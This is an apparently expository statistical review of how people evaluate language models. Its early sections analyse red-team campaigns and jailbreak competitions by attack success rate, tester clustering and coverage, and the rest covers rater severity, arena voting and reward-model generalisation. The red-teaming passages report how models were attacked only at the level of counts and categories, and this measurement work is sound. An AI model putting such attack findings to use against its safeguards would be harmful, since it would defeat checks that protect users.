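Reviewers also sorted Anthropic's sample of 1,000 attempts by type of harm. The most common types were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. Terrorism, self-harm and child abuse were among the less common. These counts measure how often testers tried each type of harm, which depends on their interests and how easily they could repeat an attempt. A tester who filled in a template could add hundreds of attempts in one category without finding anything new.

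Anthropic's researchers found a cluster of 916 attempts to obtain personal information. Two of the busiest testers could have made all of them, or a hundred people could have. The public data includes tester identifiers, so counting the different testers in each category would show which.

Some harms are missing from the crowdworkers' data. The researchers found no attacks involving code, although the models had learned some Python. Anthropic's staff also found successful types of attack that do not appear in the data. The researchers suggest that more domain experts might have filled some of these gaps.

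Adding people to a red-team campaign can uncover kinds of attack that more attempts by the same people would miss. Suppose that only one person in a hundred would ever think of a particular kind of attack. A random group of 50 has a 61% chance of including no such person, however many attempts its members make. For a group of 324, the chance is 4%.

Organisers can also assign targets. In STAR, a program wrote the instructions for each conversation by randomly choosing the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, the demographic group to target. Testers chose only the topic. This keeps the interests of the most active testers from determining the targets.

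To check coverage, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of several sources, including STAR, Anthropic's campaign and a 2023 public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference. They grouped the conversations by meaning into 20 clusters. The three largest clusters held 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's.

Random instructions therefore shifted the concentration of conversations to the topics the organisers wanted, mainly gender and racial bias and medical advice, rather than spreading conversations more evenly across all topics. In Anthropic's data, the largest clusters were requests for help with malicious acts, sexual or creative writing, and crime, although nobody had told the testers to focus on those. None of the campaigns fully overlapped with the real conversations that users had flagged as bad.

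### Campaigns with more even workloads

STAR's testers averaged 37 conversations each, and the organisers paid for time, so nobody had a financial reason to rush. *IH-Challenge* (2026) also fixed the assignments, giving each of its 127 testers in the United States ten combinations of a system and a task. Most combinations went to 17 people. The systems were GPT-5-Mini, a retrained version, and the retrained version with an output monitor.

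Testers could try each task as often as they liked, so the success rate differs depending on whether it is calculated per task or per attempt. They eventually broke GPT-5-Mini on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained version on 11.7%. Per attempt, the rates were 1.5% and 0.4%. The rate per task counts each assignment once, so a persistent tester can't dominate it. The rate per attempt falls when people keep trying after a failure, and testers averaged 52 attempts per task against the retrained model, compared with 33 against the original. Both measures favour the retrained model.

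The smallest recent study has the most even workloads. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, who are commonly stereotyped as less able. In 45-minute sessions, they tried to make chatbots express that stereotype. They made 82 attempts, an average of 4.1 each. One person made eight attempts, and another never succeeded.

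With so few attempts per person, clustering adds little uncertainty. Even an ICC of 0.20 would give a design effect of only about 1.6 if workloads were equal. The main limitations are that only 20 people took part and that they judged their own attempts. They counted 52 attempts as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as ambiguous. The success rate is 63% if the ambiguous attempts count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

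Kim and colleagues also found that participants who were more sensitive to bias had more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49. These participants' lived experience may have helped them write better prompts, as many said in interviews. They may also have been more willing to call a response harmful. Independent judges could have distinguished these explanations. The researchers report how many people used each category of prompt and how many attempts they made, which larger campaigns rarely do. Two categories had a 100% success rate, but one contained only six attempts by five people. Six successes in a row would happen 12% of the time even if the true rate were 70%.

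### Large public competitions

Public competitions attract far more attempts, but participants usually choose which targets to attack and how much effort to put in. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. Part of the $171,800 in prizes depended on the total number of successes, which gave participants a reason to make many attempts.

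The table compares the campaigns. The last column assumes an ICC of 0.05 and equal workloads. Unequal workloads would lower its values, as they do for Anthropic's campaign, where the value falls from 5,600 to 1,490. The number of attempts for *IH-Challenge* is the number of tasks times the average attempts per task.

| Campaign | People | Attempts | Average per person | Effective sample size with equal workloads |
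|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021–22 | 324 | 38,961 | 120 | 5,600 |
| STAR | 225 | 8,360 | 37 | 2,980 |
| *IH-Challenge* | 127 | about 34,300 | 270 | 2,370 |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 | 82 | 4.1 | 71 |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | almost 2,000 | about 1.8 million | 900 | 39,200 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 8,990 |

The same ICC probably does not suit every campaign. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) covers a contest with 11 challenges and 504 registrants. Only 217 registrants solved at least one challenge, and a third of those solved all 11. Some of the rest may never have tried, but the spread suggests that skill can account for much more than 5% of the variance in whether a person solves a challenge.

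Organisers sometimes deliberately choose skilled testers. After the public exercise with 457 participants described in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the organisers chose the testers for their next event from the 30 highest scorers. This is a sensible way to find vulnerabilities, but a higher success rate at the second event would not show that its models were weaker.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the organisers replaced the models' names with random labels that differed for each participant, so that people couldn't favour a famous model. Participants still chose their own targets, and the average participant attacked only about four of the 13 models. The researchers found no clear correlation between a model's success rate and its number of attackers, and they take this as evidence that the rates reflect the models. However, two models with 150 attackers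 each could have faced groups of different skill.

The organisers of the 2025 competition warn that the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model joined late, after participants had learned what worked on other models. The figures for earlier models include the period when participants were still learning.

A single participant can supply a major finding. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. The largest group contained 63 successful attacks, covering 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models, and all 63 came from one person. Three other people each supplied one of the next three groups, and the fifth came from nine people. One success is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but the data are little help in estimating how many attackers would discover such a method, and the competition might have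 missed it without that one person.

Finding a widely reusable approach also affects the success rates. For two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, successes began to accumulate much faster when participants found one. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but a copy with a few changed words still counted as a new attempt.

The published confidence intervals are too narrow to account for correlation between attempts by the same person. For scenarios in which the model used software tools, the success rate was 4.82%, with an interval from 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about as wide as it would be if all attempts were independent. Participants averaged 585 attempts each across the whole competition, so an ICC of 0.01 would make the interval at least 2.6 times as wide.

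To remove differences in who attacked which model, the researchers also tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model, except for image-based scenarios on models that could not process images. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, failing on 2.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition by a wide margin, but here it failed on 45%, fewer than Qwen3 VL (53%) or Nova 1 Premier (51%). The gap between Gemini and the other models in the competition may therefore have depended partly on which attacks people aimed at Gemini.

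This crossed design has its own bias, because most of the attacks had originally succeeded against the less robust models. The results are also noisy, since an attack did not always work again on the model where it had first worked. The researchers recommend running each attack several times.

The competition is now held regularly, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026. If the same experts return each time, their attempts are clustered across rounds as well as within them, and the attack success rate against a model may rise because the experts have improved. If participants kept the same identifiers in every round, analysts could compare how the same people perform against old and new models.

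## Re-analysis of model rankings after adjusting for severity

Anthropic's researchers adjusted their red-team results for who made each attack, but they did not publish the size of the adjustment. Other researchers have compared rankings of language models with and without adjusting for who judged them, using votes from public websites and ratings of summaries. Some rankings changed a lot, though not always because of the raters.

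### The many-facet Rasch model

Educational testers use the many-facet Rasch model when different examiners mark different essays, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply it to summaries written by language models. The model gives the log-odds of a score k over the score just below it:

log-odds of k over k − 1 = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

The output's quality is θ, the item's difficulty is δ, and the rater's severity is ρ. An item here is a dimension such as coherence or accuracy. The threshold for moving up to score k is τₖ, and in this version of the model each rater has their own thresholds.

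Suppose an output has a quality of 2, and the difficulty and the threshold for a 6 are both 0.5. For a rater of average severity (ρ = 0), the log-odds of choosing 6 over 5 are 1, a probability of 73%. For a rater with a severity of 1.5, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is 38%. An average rater would have the same 38% probability for a poorer output with a quality of 0.5. We therefore need the rater's other scores to tell whether a low score reflects a harsh rater or a poor output. If the rater also scores below colleagues on outputs they have all judged, the rater's estimated severity goes up, and so does the estimated quality of everything else that rater scored.

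Adjusting for severity only works if shared outputs connect all the raters. If two groups of raters score separate sets of outputs, adding 1 to the severity of everyone in one group and 1 to the quality of every output they scored leaves all the predictions unchanged. More ratings of this kind therefore can't show which group is harsher.

A rater's thresholds describe how the rater uses the scale. On a three-point scale, if θ − δ − ρ is zero for an output, a rater with thresholds of −2 and +2 gives it the middle score 79% of the time, and a rater with thresholds of −0.5 and +0.5 does so 45% of the time. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate a habit of staying near the middle. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish measure this habit by the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds. One sentence in their paper mistakenly describes such raters as having closely spaced thresholds, but their analysis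 correctly treats a large standard deviation as the sign of this habit.

Estimating separate thresholds for each rater takes a lot of data, because 15 raters using a seven-point scale have 90 thresholds between them. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses the same thresholds for all raters in its model of summary ratings. Shared thresholds would reduce the number here to six, but the model could not represent a rater who avoids the ends of the scale.

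### OpenAI's summary ratings

The ratings come from an OpenAI project that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested the models on news articles without further training. Raters scored the news summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

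Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed 6,312 ratings by 15 raters, covering 639 articles and 19 systems. The systems include the human-written reference summaries and Lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences; neither is a language model. Several of the others are the same model with different randomness settings.

At least two people had scored each of 371 summaries. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. These values are low partly because so many scores were 7. Two raters gave identical accuracy scores 68.5% of the time. Three of the 15 raters were consistently lenient and three others were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, rater 10, also tended to stay near the middle of the scale.

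On raw averages, the best language model was T5, fine-tuned on news summaries. A supervised OpenAI model trained on the same kind of data came second, and a model trained on human feedback came third. After the Rasch adjustment, two human-feedback models led. One had been third on raw averages, and its raters included the harsh rater 10. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw averages might lead developers to choose the wrong system.

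### Why the order changed

Part of the change in rankings came before any adjustment for raters. The human-feedback model moved from third to second when Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a partial credit model, which has no rater terms, to the rounded average of each summary's scores. Adjusting for severity cannot explain this move, but converting scores to log-odds might.

Suppose system A has two summaries that pass a test with probabilities of 50% and 98%, while both of system B's summaries pass with a probability of 80%. B has the higher average probability (80% compared with 74%), but A has the higher average log-odds (1.95 compared with 1.39). Converting to log-odds stretches differences near the top of the scale, where most of the summary ratings were.

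Severity should also have mattered little if the raters' workloads were as balanced as the paper describes. A severe rater who scores all 19 summaries of an article lowers every system's average equally, and most raters reportedly scored all 19. Many ratings seem to be missing, since 639 articles with 19 summaries each would make 12,141 summaries, nearly twice the number of ratings. But in the original results, T5 averaged 5.92 for overall quality and the larger human-feedback model 5.25, and the missing ratings would have to be very unevenly spread across systems for severity to explain that difference. If one rater scored a full point below everyone else, that rater's share of the ratings would have to be 67 percentage points higher for the human-feedback model than for T5.

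A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model to each system separately. Every fit needs an arbitrary zero point. If each fit sets the average severity of its own raters to zero, a system with a harsh panel gets no adjustment for it. If each fit sets average quality to zero, all the systems tie by definition. The unit can also differ between fits, because inconsistent raters push the quality estimates closer together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn readers to compare only the order of the systems between methods, not the values. But the order within one method is meaningful only if all 19 systems share a scale.

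When the system was added as another term in a joint model, the data could not determine its value. One likely reason is that every summary belongs to a single system, so a system's effect is the same as the average quality of its summaries. An analyst could leave out that term, fit all the summaries together, and then average the estimated quality (θ) of each system's summaries. Scores from raters who had judged several systems would put those systems on one scale.

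The separate fits also give each rater a different severity for every system, estimated from about 22 ratings on average. These estimates are noisy and may include the rater's real opinion of the system. Stiennon and colleagues report that their human-feedback models wrote news summaries about half as long as those from models trained on news. A rater who found the human-feedback summaries too short would look severe on those systems, and the adjustment would remove a genuine objection.

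Length affects the ranking in any case. At similar lengths, the human-feedback model nearly matched T5. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that, after controlling for length, raters preferred the model's summaries to the human-written ones. Whether the model deserves a higher rank therefore depends partly on whether brevity counts as a fault, which a severity adjustment cannot determine.

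Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. The analysis is more convincing as a way to check on raters. Rater 10 stood out across many systems, and a supervisor could review that person's work.

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted scores and pairwise choices together to put all systems on one scale. They used language models as judges and corrected for position, length and a judge's preference for models from its own provider. On MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, the correction changed the order of about one in ten pairs of models. Models from the judge's provider rose the most, although removing a bias in their favour should by itself have lowered them, so the corrected ranking is not clearly better.

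### Fixed and random rater effects

A regression on the scores can also adjust for severity, with a term for each system and a fixed or random effect for each rater. Suppose a lenient rater scores system X 30 times and system Y 10 times, with averages of 6.0 and 6.5. A harsh rater scores X 10 times and Y 30 times, with averages of 4.0 and 4.5. Both raters score Y half a point higher on average, but X has the higher raw average, 5.5 compared with 5.0, because most of Y's scores came from the harsh rater.

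The table shows Y's lead under each method. The random-effects results use the variances from the table of Ana, Ben and Cho (0.75 for raters and 1 for the remainder). The row with four scores per rater keeps the same averages and proportions.

| Method | Y's lead over X |
|---|---|
| Raw averages | −0.50 |
| Random effects, 4 scores per rater | +0.19 |
| Random effects, 40 scores per rater | +0.46 |
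| Fixed effects | +0.50 |

A fixed-effects model compares systems using only scores from the same rater. A random-effects model also uses some of the differences between raters, assuming that a rater's severity is unrelated to which systems they scored. That assumption is false here, so the random-effects estimate moves toward the raw averages, though this error shrinks as each rater gives more scores. Fixed effects are safer when strict raters might be assigned particular systems, while random effects are more precise when assignments are random and each rater gives only a few scores.

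If every rater scores every system equally often, the raw averages, fixed effects and random effects all give the same lead. With complete data, the Rasch model also ranks individual outputs by their total scores, even with rater-specific thresholds, because the estimate of θ depends on an output's scores only through their total. The order of systems can still change when the analyst averages θ, as it did for systems A and B.

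### Individual voters in chatbot arenas

In a public arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for one. A voter's severity affects both responses equally and so cancels out of the choice, which is why researchers look for differences in voters' reliability or taste instead.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, gave each voter a multiplier for the gap between two models' ratings. A voter with a large multiplier usually agrees with the overall ranking, and one with a negative multiplier usually votes against it. Liu and colleagues used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from 2023 and kept only people with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters, 4,321 votes and 20 models.

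The ranking stayed close to the one from ordinary Elo ratings, a chess system that updates scores after each contest. Vicuna-7B overtook Koala-13B, but differences between voters did not cause the swap, because it also occurred when all the votes were fitted at once without any voter term. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) similarly reports that removing a few preferences can reorder closely ranked models. Adding the voter multipliers improved predictions slightly, as measured by AUC. This is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen win a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen loss. It rose from 0.750 to 0.758, with a stated uncertainty of about 0.007 in each figure.

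The multipliers helped more in simulations. When Liu and colleagues corrupted some voters' choices, for example by reversing them, the resulting inconsistency in the ranking was about 30% as large with their method as with the others. Their method also identified about 90% of the corrupted voters. Liu and colleagues suggest excluding voters with negative or very low multipliers and paying more to those with high ones.

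That rule could exclude people who simply have different tastes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical population in which 60% of voters rank six models from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The 40% would get negative multipliers, and the filter would remove them as unreliable.

Haghtalab and colleagues compare this population with another that has ten equal groups, each with its own ranking of the models. Both populations produce the same share of votes for every pair of models, so their Bradley-Terry rankings are identical. Every voter's favourite in the ten-group population is among the top three, but 40% of voters in the divided population prefer model f to all of the top three. Repeated votes by the same person would reveal the difference, because in the divided population anyone who prefers b to a also prefers f to e.

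They propose that no more than roughly 1/k of users should prefer any single excluded model to the entire top k. The divided population breaks this rule, since 40% is more than a third. In tests derived from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) data, the standard ranking could break it too.

### Rankings for single voters

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena. The correlation between these individual rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.04 using Bradley-Terry and 0.43 using Elo. They conclude that overall rankings mislead most users.

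Much of this divergence could be due to chance. The average user entered 59 prompts, which is about six votes per model. Suppose the models' true Bradley-Terry scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, and a voter shares those scores exactly. The ranking computed from that voter's votes would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true ranking after 59 votes, and about 0.4 after 25. To measure real disagreement, researchers could simulate voters who all share the overall scores, then check whether actual voters diverge more than the simulated ones.

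The gap between 0.04 and 0.43 should also be read with caution, because both methods used the same votes. Liu and colleagues show that Elo updates are small steps toward the Bradley-Terry solution. Each person's Elo ratings start with all models equal, so smoothing pulls them toward a tie. It cannot create agreement with the overall ranking, although Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths each person's ranking toward the overall one. The gap more likely arises because the individual Bradley-Terry fits are unstable, since a model that wins or loses all of its few contests has no finite score.

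They also predicted people's rankings from the topics and style of their prompts, with 35% less error for Elo and 12% less for Bradley-Terry than predicting the average. However, they tested this on 18 users and chose the prediction model's design using the same 18, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new users.

Grouping voters gives each ranking more data, but if the groups are too small, each ranking again has too little. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that rankings became less stable as the number of voter groups increased. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* avoids splitting the data by fitting one model with demographic adjustments to all the votes, and weights the results to match the census. The model makes the same prediction for two people in the same demographic groups, so it treats differences in their individual tastes as noise. *Efficient Bayesian Inference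 from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead models each rater's quality, with prior distributions that smooth the estimates.

Many arena datasets do not allow this kind of re-analysis. The data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) do not identify voters, so the analysis treats each vote as coming from a different user. *What Wins a Vote?* checks its French arena ranking by resampling whole weeks, but cautions that this does not replace clustering by user. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that closely related models do not fit the Bradley-Terry assumption that each model has a single score. This may be because voters differ in how much they like features that related models share, or because the similarity affects each individual vote. Arena data cannot separate the two explanations.

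The 2023 data allow a rough estimate of how much clustering matters. The 115 active users were under 1% of the 13,383 people in the dataset but entered about a fifth of the prompts. If each prompt led to one vote, a randomly chosen vote came from someone who had cast about 25 votes on average. Those votes were spread over 20 models, so a randomly chosen vote about a particular model came from someone who had cast, on average, only three or four votes about it. If personal leanings toward that model accounted for 5% of the variance, the design effect would be about 1.1 and the usual margin of error would be about 6% too narrow. Individual habits therefore affect an arena with thousands of occasional voters much less than a panel of 15 raters, although the arena's voters may not resemble the public.

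## Tests of whether reward models learn their raters

A reward model trained on a small team's choices may learn the team's habits as well as what people generally prefer. Researchers can test for this by training a model on some raters' choices, then comparing its accuracy on new choices by those raters and on choices by other people. If it is less accurate for the other people, it may have learned something particular to its own raters.

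### OpenAI's test in 2022

The best-known version of this test comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 on human preferences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) divided their roughly 40 contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those in the held-out group. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for new contractors.

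Two contractors agreed about 72.6% of the time. At that level of agreement, even a reward model that predicted the majority choice on every pair would match individual choices at most 84% of the time.

The raters left out were close colleagues of those in the training groups. All of them had passed a screening test that partly measured agreement with OpenAI's researchers, and they shared instructions and a chat room. The gap between these contractors and the public could be larger.

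OpenAI also hired a second team from the same vendors to compare the finished models, but did not give them the screening test. This team strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 too, so the result did not depend on the tastes of the people who had trained the model.

### What the gap measures

Raters can disagree even when the gap is small. Suppose half of them always choose the longer response and half always choose the shorter one. An ordinary reward model has no information about who is choosing, so it predicts about 50% of choices correctly, both for its own raters and for new ones. The gap is zero even though the two halves disagree about every pair.

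Such a model learns one rater's taste mainly through that rater's effect on the average. With four training groups of eight people and equal workloads, each person contributes 1/32 of the average. In a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed preferences, the resulting gap would be about 0.4 percentage points if stable personal tastes explained 20% of the variation in choices. Even if tastes explained everything that the reward model failed to predict, the gap would be only about 1.3 points.

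OpenAI's gap of 2.8 points therefore probably has other causes too. If a few contractors did most of the work, each had more influence on the average. Contractors wrote some of the prompts, so a model might recognise a person's style if that person also judged the responses. With only five groups of about eight people, chance could also account for part of the gap.

Memorization could also explain the gap. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 overlapping comparisons per prompt. The gap isolates the effect of the rater only if both accuracy figures come from prompts that the model never saw in training. Eldagla and colleagues tested the method from *LoRe* (2025), which gives each user personal weights on a set of shared reward functions. It predicted 99.5% of the choices it was trained on but only 61% of new ones.

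### Newer versions of the test

Recent studies distinguish more carefully between new raters and new material. *LoRe* defines "seen accuracy" as accuracy on new prompts and responses for people in the training data, and "unseen accuracy" as accuracy for people outside it. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trains language models to predict how individuals judge texts, keeps test raters out of training but allows the same texts in the training and test sets. A model could therefore score well by memorizing how other people judged a text.

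*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses four sets of data: a training set, the same users with new prompts, new users with the same prompts, and new users with new prompts. Comparing the two sets with new prompts shows the effect of changing only the users.

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent repeat of OpenAI's test in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. The paper is mainly about personalization, but they also trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and reported its accuracy for seen and new users. TL;DR contains comparisons of Reddit summaries, and PersonalLLM is a benchmark with simulated users.

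| Dataset | Accuracy for seen users | Accuracy for new users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 60.0% | 60.2% | −0.2 |
| TL;DR, 100 training comparisons per user | 59.9% | 59.0% | 0.9 |
| TL;DR, 150 training comparisons per user | 61.5% | 60.4% | 1.1 |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse setting | 90.3% | 90.5% | −0.2 |

The TL;DR gaps are not much larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.6 to 0.7 points). They also come from the same users, so the second gap adds little independent evidence. On PRISM, we would expect a gap near zero however much people differ, because each participant has little influence on an average over so many.

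*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* introduces PReF, a method with parameters for each user. On PersonalLLM data, PReF scored 94.4% for seen users and 81.1% for new ones, while the ordinary model had no gap between the two groups.

Eldagla and colleagues found that their method gained 2.9 points for new users on Community Alignment, almost as much as the 3.0 points it gained for users in the training data.

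### The PRISM ratings

Measuring how individual raters differ requires a model with parameters for each rater. PRISM suits this because its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, have permanent identifiers and scored individual responses on a 100-point scale as well as choosing between them. *PEARL* (2026) reports 68,371 scored responses, or about 46 per person. Lee and colleagues report that each person's responses come from an average of only 5.7 conversations.

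PRISM's participants did not share prompts, so a low average score from one participant may reflect that person's severity or questions that the models answered badly. An analyst can use a reward model's scores to adjust for response quality, but those scores are imperfect. The reward model that Raj trained on PRISM correctly predicted 64.0% of choices by people outside its training data.

### A slope and an offset for each rater

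Raj's method, PEBS (per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage), leaves the reward model unchanged and adds a straight line for each person:

score = slope × r + offset + remainder

Here r is the reward model's score for a response. The slope is the number of points a person adds when r rises by one unit, and the offset is the score they give when r is zero. If Ana has a slope of 5 and an offset of 60, she gives a response with r = 2 a score of 70. Ben, with a slope of 10 and an offset of 40, gives the same response a score of 60. The slope measures scale use, and a low offset indicates severity.

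PEBS first fits a line to each person's ratings, then pulls the slope and the offset toward the average. To see how far it should pull an offset, let τ² be the variance of true offsets between people, and V the variance of the error in one person's estimated offset. If PEBS keeps a fraction w of that person's estimated deviation from the average, the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² × τ² + w² × V

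The first term is the cost of ignoring part of a real difference, and the second is the cost of trusting noise. The sum is smallest when its derivative with respect to w is zero, which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

This is the partial-pooling fraction from the example with Ana, Ben and Cho. To estimate τ², PEBS subtracts the average V from the variance of the fitted offsets, much like the subtraction of the remainder's mean square in the small table.

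On PRISM, Raj estimated τ² at 115.7 (a standard deviation of 10.8 points) and the standard deviation of the remainder at 23.5 points. If r is centred for each person, V for n ratings is 23.5² / n, or about 552 / n. After five ratings, V is 110 and w is 0.51. If those five ratings average 20 points above the shared line, PEBS raises that person's offset by about 10 points.

The table gives the expected squared error in the offset under each approach.

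| Ratings per person | w | Use the average offset | Use the person's own estimate | Use PEBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.51 | 116 | 110 | 57 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 116 | 28 | 22 |
| 46 | 0.91 | 116 | 12 | 11 |

Slopes take more data to estimate. Their variance between people is 26.2. If r has a variance of 1 across the responses that a person rated, PEBS would keep 19% of that person's estimated deviation from the average slope after five ratings and 49% after twenty.

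### Results for 1,394 raters

Raj tested PEBS on the 1,394 participants with at least six ratings, fitting the lines to four fifths of each person's ratings and predicting the rest. The root mean squared error was 25.52 points with one line for everyone, 23.73 with separate lines and no pooling, and 23.33 with PEBS. Compared with the single line, PEBS lowered the error by 8.6%, or about 16% in squared error.

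Most of this improvement comes from the offsets. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while adjusting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information. PEBS therefore mostly learns how high each person's ratings tend to be.

The estimated variances imply an ICC of 115.7 / (115.7 + 552) = 0.17 for ratings by the same person, after allowing for the reward model's score. If all 1,500 people had scored the same number of responses, PRISM's 68,371 ratings would estimate an average rating about as precisely as 7,800 independent ones. Collecting more ratings from the same people could raise that figure to at most about 8,700.

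Part of that ICC may reflect differences between conversations rather than people. The random split puts responses from the same conversation in both the training and test data, so a person's offset can absorb the effects of a conversation's topic or how well it went. Raj repeated the analysis with stricter splits.

| Test ratings | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Random fifth of each person's ratings | 8.58% |
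| Most recent fifth | 7.55% |
| An entire conversation | 5.88% |

When PEBS has to predict scores in a new conversation, its improvement shrinks by about a third, to a 5.88% reduction in error. This smaller reduction is better evidence of a habit that a person carries from one conversation to another. In the same test, P-GenRM, which groups people into learned types, reduced the error by 8.13%. A slope and an offset may therefore miss some predictable differences between people, though P-GenRM may also have predicted scores better for other reasons.

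Even with PEBS, the root-mean-square prediction error is more than 23 points. That error combines the reward model's mistakes with raters' inconsistency and their tastes for particular content. These sources cannot be separated in PRISM because only one person rated each response.

### How much data PEBS needs, and who loses

PEBS beat the shared line once each person had five ratings, while separate lines needed 20 to match it. With about three ratings per person, PEBS did worse than the shared line. The best weight could not increase the average squared error if PEBS's variances and assumptions were right, so something in the estimates must fail with so little data, perhaps because a line through three noisy points is unstable.

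PEBS also increased the error for 392 people (28%). Raj warns that shrinkage may misrepresent people with unusual rating habits, especially if they gave few ratings and belong to underrepresented groups. But the 28% figure compares PEBS with the shared line, which ignores unusual habits completely.

The formula suggests that most of those who lose are people close to the average. If someone's true offset differs from the average by b, PEBS is expected to do better than the average offset when

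b² > w × V / (2 − w)

With 36 ratings for fitting, about four fifths of PRISM's average, the threshold is 3.5 points. If offsets follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of people would deviate by less than that. A personal adjustment helps them little, and its noise adds a small error. PEBS works better than the shared line for people with extreme offsets, although an unpooled estimate might work better still for some of them.

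### Why accuracy on pairs stays the same

The reward model identified the preferred response in 68.3% of pairs, both with the shared line and with PEBS. This is higher than the 64.0% for people outside the training data, probably because the evaluation included many people whose choices were in that data.

A person's offset cancels when PEBS compares two responses, as severity does in any pairwise comparison. A positive slope cannot change which response scores higher, and only one of the 1,394 people had a negative slope after shrinkage. PEBS can therefore predict people's scores better without getting better at predicting which response they choose.

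Raj also reports that PEBS lowered the negative log-likelihood of people's choices by 5.7%. This measure penalises a model for giving low probability to the choice a person made. The median change was close to zero, so a minority of pairs accounted for the improvement. Raj attributes the improvement to people with atypical offsets, but that explanation cannot be right if the calculation uses the difference between two scores by the same person.

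Slopes could produce the same pattern. Suppose the reward model ranks a pair incorrectly by one unit. If the likelihood uses calibrated scores in points, a slope of 10 gives a penalty of 10.0 and a slope of 5 gives 5.0. When the reward model ranks the pair correctly by the same margin, halving the slope from 10 to 5 adds less than 0.01 to the penalty. Lowering the slopes of a few people whose choices the reward model predicts badly could therefore improve the mean a lot and leave the median almost unchanged.

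In a further experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs with the corrected rewards and trained new language models on them. Accuracy for people outside the training data rose by 8.8 points with one model and 12.9 with another. But if relabelling means choosing the response with the higher corrected reward, the uncorrected reward model would give the same labels for nearly everyone. A comparison with labels from the uncorrected model would show whether the rater adjustment contributed to the gains.

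### Other base models and other kinds of data

Raj found improvements on PRISM and on PluriHarms' harm ratings with reward models built from Qwen, Gemma and Llama. The failures with other base models occurred on HelpSteer2, which has no rater identifiers. Raj treated its five scoring categories (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as separate raters.

A reward model based on Phi-3 and trained to predict coherence reduced the error on coherence scores by 42%. PEBS increased the error by 171% with Llama-3-8B and by 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. In both failures, the reward model gave nearly the same prediction for many responses. Fitting a slope is difficult when the predictions hardly vary, although Raj does not claim that this caused the failures. These results are a warning about using PEBS with a poor reward model, but they provide no evidence about differences between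 people.

PEBS hardly helped on MultiPref, which does have real raters. The raters chose among five ordered answers about which of two responses was better and by how much. Raj's formula forecasts the improvement from the estimated variances and the number of ratings. It was accurate to within 0.2 points on four other datasets, but for MultiPref it predicted an 18.0% reduction in error, and the actual reduction was 0.5%.

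Raj's explanation is that five ordered categories do not fit a model with normally distributed scores. PEBS also has less to correct in this kind of data. Offsets had supplied most of the improvement on PRISM, but MultiPref's raters compared two responses, so their severity cancelled out before they gave an answer.

### Demographics and the fitted lines

Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency predicted people's slopes and offsets on PRISM. After correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offset remained statistically significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets.

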